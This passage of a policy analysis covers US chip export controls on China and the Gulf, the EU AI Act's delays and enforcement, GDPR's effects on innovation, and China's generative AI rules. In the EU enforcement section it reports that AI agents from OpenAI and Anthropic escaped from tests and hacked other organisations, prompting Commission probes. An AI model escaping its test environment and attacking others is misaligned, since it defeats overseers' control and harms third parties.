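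In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much stronger H200, this time for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The main conditions are:

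- Sales must not delay any American customer's order, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number of the same chip sold for use in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The first condition looks more like industrial policy than military security. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) worried that scarce memory would go into chips for Chinese rather than American buyers.

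Trump said sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would keep American chipmakers ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants American technology to be the global standard. This is a version of the leverage argument. Developers who write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform find it hard to switch, and Huawei loses customers whose money and feedback would help it improve.

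It is hard to keep Chinese companies buying American chips while also denying China the means to build advanced AI. These companies will choose an American chip over Huawei's only if it is better, and a better chip helps them build better AI. The administration blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, which may also have given China another reason to find a substitute without denying it much.

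For chipmaking tools, the industrial policy and national security arguments mostly support the same approach, since China needs the tools to make its own substitutes for Nvidia's chips. In August 2025, while loosening the rules on chips, the administration ended a waiver that let some foreign companies send tools to their factories in China without a licence. BIS said it would let those factories keep running but not expand or upgrade. It also justified ending the waiver on commercial grounds, saying that no American-owned factory had the same privilege.

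### What is at stake in a better chip

| Nvidia chip | Performance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast | Allowed with a licence |
| H200 | Almost six times as powerful as the H20 | Allowed with a licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |
| B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip | More than twice as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 | Blocked |
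| Blackwell | About 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training | Blocked |
| Rubin | One generation newer than Blackwell | Blocked |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, made the H200 and Blackwell comparisons, which Reuters reported in *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The institute also made the B30A estimate, which The Decoder reported in *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

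The administration argues that the chips it allows are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). That is true, but Moolenaar thinks it is the wrong comparison. He would compare exports with the best chip China can make in large numbers, and set a limit that stays just ahead of it. By that standard, the H200 is a big improvement for Chinese buyers, even though American companies have better chips.

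A government that allows H200 exports also has to consider how many are sold. If a Blackwell chip is 1.5 times as fast as an H200, a developer can make up much of the difference by buying 50% more H200s and using more electricity. The extra chips don't make up all of it, because connecting more chips wastes some of their computing power.

### The Gulf and rented computing power

The case for selling has been easier to apply in the Gulf, where governments want American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. These are Blackwell chips, which China can't buy. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* page says the approvals will promote "continued American AI dominance".

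In July 2026 BIS let the UAE government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence. It cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, and the UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American data centres. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, had objected to the 2025 approvals for two Gulf countries because of their human rights records and close relations with China, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*.

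In November 2026 BIS replaced the diffusion rule and restricted rentals of computing power. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give companies based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rent out this much have 90 days to get a licence. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, is exempt.

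The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). American companies may be easier to police, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

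The legal basis for restricting remote access to AI chips is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals.

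### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the quarter when the H20 ban began, could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips, and expected to lose about $8 billion of orders in the next quarter, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. China had accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue the year before, Duffy (2025) reported in *Nvidia says it’s missing out on China sales*.

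But Nvidia's revenue still doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China made up $2.4 billion of this, or about 2%. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter without any data-centre chip sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

The investment bank Jefferies thinks the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while Kress expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress has an interest in reassuring investors. Still, if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, restrictions on China mainly change who gets the chips, though they would cost Nvidia more if the shortage ended.

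Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to the effect of the export controls. Nvidia became the first company to be worth $4 trillion in July 2025, just after months without H20 sales to China. Its value fell from a peak of about $5 trillion to $3.6 trillion in late 2026, but Huang also briefly lost his job over a scandal at that time.

The long-term cost could be larger, because Nvidia expects China's AI chip market to grow to about $50 billion a year, and American controls leave more of it to Huawei. In effect, the United States is protecting a foreign competitor in the way governments usually protect their own infant industries.

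### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Moolenaar's 2025 letter put Huawei's expected output at only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The Huawei figure is rough, because it assumed that the chips' manufacturer would make no more than in 2024, and it is also out of date. According to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investors' report, Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

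The same report cites Institute for Progress estimates that China should have computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and was on course to add the equivalent of 1.3 million more in 2027, about half of it through remote access. If the new rule stopped all remote access and Chinese companies found no replacement, the 2027 increase would fall to the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. The institute estimates that rented foreign chips already provide 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

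Chinese companies say the restrictions hurt them. Martin Lau, president of the technology company Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, citing ABC News, reports that several Chinese labs are lengthening the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. Tencent loses from the rule and may want it changed, but longer release cycles would hurt the labs themselves. If the longer cycles last, their effect should be visible in the gap between American and Chinese models.

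Smuggling weakens the controls, though its scale is uncertain. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, told a Senate committee in December that he believed it was happening.

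Researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The developers may have rented the chips abroad, so the patterns don't prove smuggling.

Nvidia has built software that can check which country a chip is in, and said in late November that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use the software. Congress may require location checks through the Chip Security Act, which Nvidia has opposed.

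### What China would have done anyway

China's government wanted to replace foreign technology with or without US controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign firms as domestic ones caught up. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls.

The decision to allow H200 sales partly tests whether American restrictions were the main thing keeping Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips. If they were, purchases should have recovered once the restrictions eased. Chinese companies did try to buy. Between December 2025 and May 2026, applicants sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, and BIS approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The approved chips' combined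 computing power equals roughly half of China's estimated total at the end of 2026.

Few H200 chips reached mainland China, largely because Beijing kept them out. In January it reportedly told some companies that it would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. About 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without explaining why.

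So American controls can't explain most of China's shortage of H200s in 2026. But the test doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the United States had never restricted chips. By late 2025, the American rules had been changing for three years, which might make any government hesitate to depend on American chips.

The effect of the controls is clearer for Blackwell chips and advanced chipmaking tools, which the United States still withholds. Chinese developers have rented advanced chips abroad, and prosecutors allege that smugglers have sold others. Buyers would have little reason to turn to either source if Huawei could supply equally good chips. The controls have probably slowed China's AI industry, but the available figures don't show by how much.

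### Charging for licences

Moolenaar objected to the 15% deal because it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that improve China's AI. The fee does not reduce any security risk the chips pose. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce Department official under President Obama, said trading national security for commercial gain was a terrible mistake. Meeks argued that H200 sales conflict with the 2018 export control law, which makes it US policy to restrict exports of goods that would significantly strengthen another country's military.

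The White House replied that it could both raise money and protect national security, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). It could do both if officials decide that a chip is safe before they consider the fee. But nearly a third of the chips approved by May 2026 were for four companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, which makes it harder to believe that security always came first. The Commerce Department says its rule adds significant security requirements.

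The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% charge on China-bound AI chips as a tariff when they enter the United States from Taiwan for testing. It imposes the tariff under a law meant for imports that threaten national security, yet it then licenses the same chips for sale to China.

So far the sums are small. Even if the tariff applied to all $2.4 billion of licensed sales in Nvidia's latest quarter, it would raise only $600 million. The administration has also refused to allow Blackwell sales, which could bring in much more, and has restricted chip rentals despite the possible cost to Nvidia. Those decisions suggest that revenue isn't its main motive. Revenue would be a stronger incentive to allow sales if Beijing let the chips in, because the US government would then collect money on hundreds of thousands of them.

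## The EU AI Act, from building a market to protecting competitiveness

American companies complain that fifty states could write fifty different AI laws. European officials had the same worry about their own countries and responded with one strict law, the AI Act of 2024. They expected common rules to help European companies by creating a larger market. Since 2025, they have been delaying and trimming those rules to help the same companies.

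### Trust and the single market

The economic case goes back to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, thought lack of trust was one of the main reasons people were slow to use AI, along with a lack of investment and skills. It therefore justified regulation as a way to build trust. It also said it would strive to "export its values across the world", an early version of the rule-export argument.

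Europe was weak in consumer platforms, and its AI investment in 2016 was about €3.2 billion, compared with €12.1 billion in North America. But the Commission expected much of the next wave of data to come from industry and public services, where European firms were stronger. A reputation for safety could win customers in those markets. This plan looked less promising once general-purpose models, most of them American, became central to the industry.

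The Commission also feared that national rules would split the market. Malta had introduced voluntary certification for AI, Denmark was trying out a data-ethics seal, and a German commission wanted five levels of regulation.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Union, 2024) therefore rests mainly on Article 114, the treaty provision that allows common rules to make the single market work. In the Act's preamble, the EU warned that diverging national rules could fragment the market and reduce legal certainty. This warning is weak evidence of what lawmakers wanted, because they had to present the Act as a market measure to pass it under Article 114.

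The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. Under Recital 24 of the Act, this holds whether a public body or a private company does the work. The EU therefore can't easily justify the Act as a source of military strength, the way American officials justify their own AI policies.

### How common rules could enlarge the market

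Suppose a Dutch company makes software that screens job applicants, and would earn €80,000 in each EU country before paying for compliance. Complying with national laws would cost it €50,000 per country. Complying with a single, stricter EU law would cost it €200,000 in total.

| Rules | Profit if it sells in all 27 countries | Profit if it sells only at home |
|---|---|---|
| No AI law anywhere | €2.16 million | €80,000 |
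| 27 national laws | €810,000 | €30,000 |
| One EU law | €1.96 million | −€120,000 |

These invented figures show why an expensive common rule can still help a company that wants to expand. A company that sells only at home loses, because it can't spread the cost across several countries, and it may close or never start.

The benefit depends on what would have happened without the EU law. In this example, the law saves the company money only if at least five countries would otherwise have passed their own. If no country would have done so, the company is €200,000 worse off, unless the law makes buyers more willing to use its software. The company's earnings in each country would have to rise by just over 9% to offset that loss.

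An American company selling in all 27 countries gets the same savings. European firms gain an advantage over it only if they find the rules easier to follow. There is some evidence that investors expected companies established in Europe to benefit. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an IMF study of share prices around the Commission's proposal of the Act in April 2021, found higher returns for firms that combined a deeper EU presence with faster hiring of AI staff. But these firms could include American companies with large European businesses, and investors were judging a draft before anyone had paid the costs of complying with it.

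### What the Act requires

The Act's duties depend mostly on how risky a use of AI is. General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have separate rules.

| Category | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Banned | February 2025 |
| High risk because of the use | Screening job or loan applicants | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
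| High risk because of the product | Safety components in medical devices or lifts | Largely the same | August 2028, delayed from August 2027 |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Telling people that AI is involved | August 2026, with four extra months for some existing systems |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost none | – |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Documentation and summaries of training data, plus risk assessment for the most advanced | August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |

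The trust argument depends heavily on the high-risk rules, because they cover the hospitals, banks and employers that the Commission hoped to reassure. These rules don't apply yet, so nobody can tell whether they make these buyers more willing to use AI.

### Why the EU changed course

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) says the report treated regulation as one of the main causes of Europe's competitiveness gap, because compliance diverts resources from research to paperwork. A year later Draghi called for pausing the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems.

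Draghi also wanted Europe to build more. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission set out to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also promised companies more help complying with the Act, and in November it proposed changing the Act.

The result was the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the high-risk duties and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were behind schedule, which made the rules more expensive to follow than lawmakers had expected. This is a narrower complaint than Draghi's, because a company can object to missing standards without objecting to the rules themselves.

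Other changes will outlast the delay:

- AI that merely improves a product's convenience or efficiency won't normally count as a safety component, so fewer products will be high-risk.
- Machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write similar requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028.
- Concessions for small companies now extend to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps.
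- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The delay may also have lasting effects. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Sixteen more months will let more systems qualify for this exemption and give companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

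Not every change loosened the Act. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

### Enforcement against the largest developers

The EU postponed the high-risk rules but began enforcing those for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate models, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of annual sales. The office hired 38 more people for this work, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

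On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. One set concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about AI agents that had escaped from tests during the summer and hacked other organisations. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official said the rules don't apply during tests but do if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione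 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The timing is mixed evidence of protectionism. Machine builders, one of Europe's industrial strengths, got relief, while enforcement began with general-purpose models, a market that American companies lead. But the delay also helps American companies that sell high-risk systems, and the rules for general-purpose models bind France's Mistral too. The attacks by AI agents gave the Commission a safety reason to act as well.

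### Buying European cloud services and chips

In June 2026 the Commission turned to the independence argument. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not depend on others for technology that keeps hospitals running and energy grids stable, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty plan amid fears of foreign dependence*. The Commission proposed two laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a new Chips Act. In *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026), the trade association techUK described this as a shift from regulating technology to building it.

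The cloud proposal aims to triple European data-centre capacity in five to seven years and would create four levels of "sovereignty" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Some requirements concern where a provider processes data, while the stricter ones cover ownership and protection from foreign interference, according to Computer Weekly's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle*. The chips proposal would speed up permits for factories, which take on average 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing places.

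European cloud providers' combined market share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. Government contracts could give them more reliable income. But if only European providers can meet the strictest level, the test works like the standard only Airbus could meet in the aircraft example, and public bodies may pay more for worse services. Several companies and groups, most of them from outside the EU, already call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

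Other critics, including Warso and Irion (2026) in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the act to preserve the status quo. Warso and Irion object that it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information-security risk, and that its legal threshold, a contribution to preserving public order, excludes much of what governments do. Neither law has passed. Even if both do, European data centres will still need American AI chips for years, so the policy would protect Europe against losing a cloud service sooner than against losing its supply of chips.

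### What privacy law did to investment and apps

Draghi's case against regulation relies on the claim that it slows innovation. Most of the evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, because researchers have had years to study it.

NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and two colleagues of 97,717 venture investments in the EU and the United States between 2014 and 2019. After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The falls were largest for companies that worked with data and those raising money for the first time. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in investment by Europeans.

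This suggests that GDPR made European start-ups harder for distant investors to judge. American investors began joining Europeans in deals more often, and the drop in their investment shrank over time. Part of Europe's estimated loss of $1.6 billion a year may therefore have been a cost of adjusting to the law.

The effect on apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, and found that GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the loss of new apps is more worrying because nobody knows which would have succeeded. The paper estimates that GDPR reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, so it can't show whether the law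 was worthwhile.

### Can good rules spur innovation?

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed regulation can lead companies to invent things that offset some or all of its cost. The weak version of this "Porter hypothesis" is that rules prompt some innovation, and the strong version is that they make companies more competitive than they would have been otherwise. Tomić and Dragičević note that the weak version has some support, while the strong one is still contested.

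In studies of AI patents, privacy rules redirected research, as the weak version predicts, but companies do not seem to have gained enough to support the strong version. *Data-Biased Innovation* examines patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. After GDPR, applicants that depended more on EU markets filed more patents for AI methods that need little data and fewer for methods that need a lot. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), an article on this research, adds that GDPR appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened established firms. *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) also associates GDPR with less AI innovation in the countries it affected.

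Tomić and Dragičević reach a more favourable conclusion from 4.7 million European patent applications. They compare patenting before and after three EU policies, then repeat the comparison for patents that meet a quality test.

| Policy and technology | EU growth | US growth | EU growth, higher-quality patents | US growth, higher-quality patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, privacy technology | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
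| Green Deal, climate technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| AI Act, core AI | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

EU patenting grew in every case, so the strongest claim, that European regulation kills innovation, is wrong. It is much less clear whether the rules helped. A patent passes the quality test if it has applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three. A patent by inventors from France, Germany and Belgium therefore passes, but one by inventors from three American states does not, so more cooperation within Europe could look like better research.

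The figures for the AI Act are even weaker evidence. They compare 2016–2020 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act and three years before it became law. European AI companies may have been doing well at the time for other reasons.

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and US research spending as a share of the economy. They attribute much larger shares to fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. The shares add up to more than 150% because the causes overlap. Their measure of regulation is a general index of product-market rules, which may reflect little of privacy or AI law. The estimate is a reason not to blame regulation for the whole gap, but it doesn't measure what the AI Act costs.

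In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied six years of data on medical devices that use AI. They found no lasting, statistically significant change in device approvals or patent filings after the EU announced the Act. Since the duties on such devices don't start until 2028, this mostly shows that companies did not give up before those duties applied.

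Rules can attract investment. Santos, Martins and Soares (2026) estimate that the EU's crypto-asset regulation raised venture funding for the exchanges and other start-ups it covered by 7% to 9%, compared with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. Late-stage companies received all the measurable gain. Investors in established companies may value legal certainty most, which would also help explain why privacy rules were harder on new firms. If the AI Act works in the same way, it may help Europe's larger AI companies grow while making it harder to start new ones.

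### Has the Act spread abroad?

Anu Bradford's Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, depends partly on companies preferring one standard everywhere. AI companies often treat Europe differently instead. For example, Meta and Apple have held back AI models or features in the EU, and Elon Musk has blamed GDPR for limits on X's use of European data to train AI.

The Act may have more influence over how developers train and test their most advanced models, because training and testing are harder to vary by region. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. But the three signatories had already published their own safety policies, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Act made.

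Some governments have copied parts of the Act. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI by risk, Vietnam adopted a risk-based law a year later, and South Korea regulates "high-impact" systems. Canada's bill had a similar category but lapsed in Parliament in January 2025. Colorado has weakened its own law on high-risk AI, and Japan chose a law without fines.

The idea of regulating AI by risk has spread more widely than the Act's specific duties. The idea is also obvious, and not every country that uses it took it from the EU. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that postponing key parts of the Act weakens the Brussels effect. The delay at least leaves other governments without evidence about whether the high-risk rules work, and with little reason to adopt such rules before Europe does.

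### American pressure on European rules

In February 2025 Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules targeted American companies. In April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" as part of a trade deal, although the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Days later Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept such rules, which supported the argument for European independence.

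US pressure became more specific in November 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. In December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral among the possible targets.

The contents of the Digital Omnibus suggest that European industry influenced it more than Washington did, although the delay could look like a concession because the Commission had proposed the package only five days before Lutnick's demand. Machine builders and smaller European companies received the most specific relief, while the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to the leading American developers, stayed largely intact. Washington's main complaints also concerned other laws, on online platforms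 and digital markets.

Pressure could still affect how strictly the Commission enforces the Act. Bloomberg notes that investigating Anthropic and OpenAI could increase tensions with Washington, which has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. The Commission can avoid a confrontation without changing any law, by delaying an investigation or accepting promises instead of imposing a fine.

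## China's AI rules as a tool of industrial policy

China's government planned its AI laws as part of an industrial strategy, whereas the EU passed a strict AI law first and worried about competitiveness later. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), listed laws, ethical norms, technical standards and safety supervision among the means of reaching that goal, alongside tax relief and training. It also encouraged companies to help write international standards so that Chinese AI products would sell better abroad, which is a commercial version of the rule-export argument.

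The State Council's plan aimed for a core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that the industry was already worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025. That is more than three times the 2025 target, though "core" AI is a loose category and the government compiles the figures itself. The plan may also explain little of this growth. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

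### How regulators softened the 2023 rules

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The final version came three months later. The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the interim administrative provisions on generative AI services* and Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) describe several of the changes, and comparing the draft with the final version shows others.

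| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for companies and researchers that don't serve the public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these |
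| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Providers must stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Users' identity | Providers must check it | No such duty in these rules |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
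| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No fines of their own |

Some of these changes were unavoidable. No developer can guarantee that a language model's answers are true, so enforcing the draft literally would have meant banning the product. Dropping the ban on profiling is better evidence that regulators wanted to help business, because companies could have complied with the ban and users lost a protection. The narrower security assessment requirement may exempt fewer services than it appears to, since almost any popular chatbot could influence public opinion.

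Regulators also added a section on supporting innovation and a statement that development and security are equally important, according to Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*. Article 6 of the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in English from AGORA, promotes shared computing power and public training data. It also encourages companies to use "secure and trustworthy" chips and software, wording that lets officials favour domestic suppliers without naming them.

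The CAC wrote the draft alone but issued the final rules with six other bodies, including the state planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, according to Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun. These bodies are responsible for economic growth, which may explain much of the softening. The final rules kept the political requirements that AI services uphold "core socialist values" and not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state.

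### Who carries the burden

Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it normally has to register the underlying model and pass a security assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the assessment's requirements in a technical document in February 2024. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

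This work costs a small developer about as much as a large one, so it favours companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. But a start-up can avoid most of it by building its product on a model that someone else has registered. The 2024 document told companies that use another developer's model to choose a registered one, which excluded the leading American models. That protects Chinese developers from competition, though perhaps only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

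Registration has become routine. In 2026, local authorities in Shanghai and Beijing were still announcing two or three newly registered services at a time, according to headlines on the Chinese business site Yicai.

China's labelling rules, by contrast, are most likely meant to prevent deception, because they apply to Chinese and foreign services alike and do little to help any particular company. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's data. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated.

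### Combining rules with support

European officials hope that rules will persuade hospitals and banks to trust AI, but China's government can also tell state-owned companies and public bodies to use it. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and other areas. The programme's targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

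Public money supports both the supply of AI and the demand for it. State-backed investors set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025. Some cities give companies "computing vouchers" that pay part of the cost of renting computing power. A start-up can therefore rent subsidised chips, build on a registered model and sell to a public body with adoption targets to meet. However, adoption targets reward officials for buying AI whether or not it is useful, and the subsidies carry the usual risks of infant-industry protection.

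The government also encourages developers to release open-weight models. "Open-source and open" was one of the four principles of the 2017 plan, according to DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, and AI Plus asks universities to give students credit for open-source work. This makes sense for a country short of chips, because a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own hardware, and the developer gains a user abroad without needing more computing power. Other Chinese companies can improve the model instead of starting again. The US government can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, though some American politicians want to restrict Chinese models.

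A developer that releases a model's weights gives up revenue, and its foreign competitors can study the model too. Chinese companies seem free to decide whether this is worthwhile. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but in 2025 it kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max private. Open release also threatens political control less than it might seem to, because although people abroad can strip out a model's political restrictions, anyone who offers the altered version to the Chinese public has to meet the same content rules as everyone else.

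### Does growth or political control come first?

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that outsiders pay too much attention to how restrictive China's AI rules look. In Zhang's view, the rules do little to protect the Chinese public. They mainly signal to companies, investors, courts and local officials that the government wants the industry to grow, and coordinate these groups' efforts. Zhang thinks lenient enforcement may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but also increases the risk of accidents because regulators may react too late.

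The table above supports Zhang's view on privacy and fines. A February 2024 case also supports Zhang's view. The Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission, but it awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), which a company can treat as a minor business expense.

The opposing view is that the Communist Party puts its own control first and helps industry only where doing so doesn't threaten that control. The best evidence is that regulators long delayed the launch of Baidu's ERNIE Bot in 2023, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. If growth had been the priority, regulators could have let Baidu launch and fix problems later, as they let companies do with copyright problems. The detailed tests for political content also support this view.

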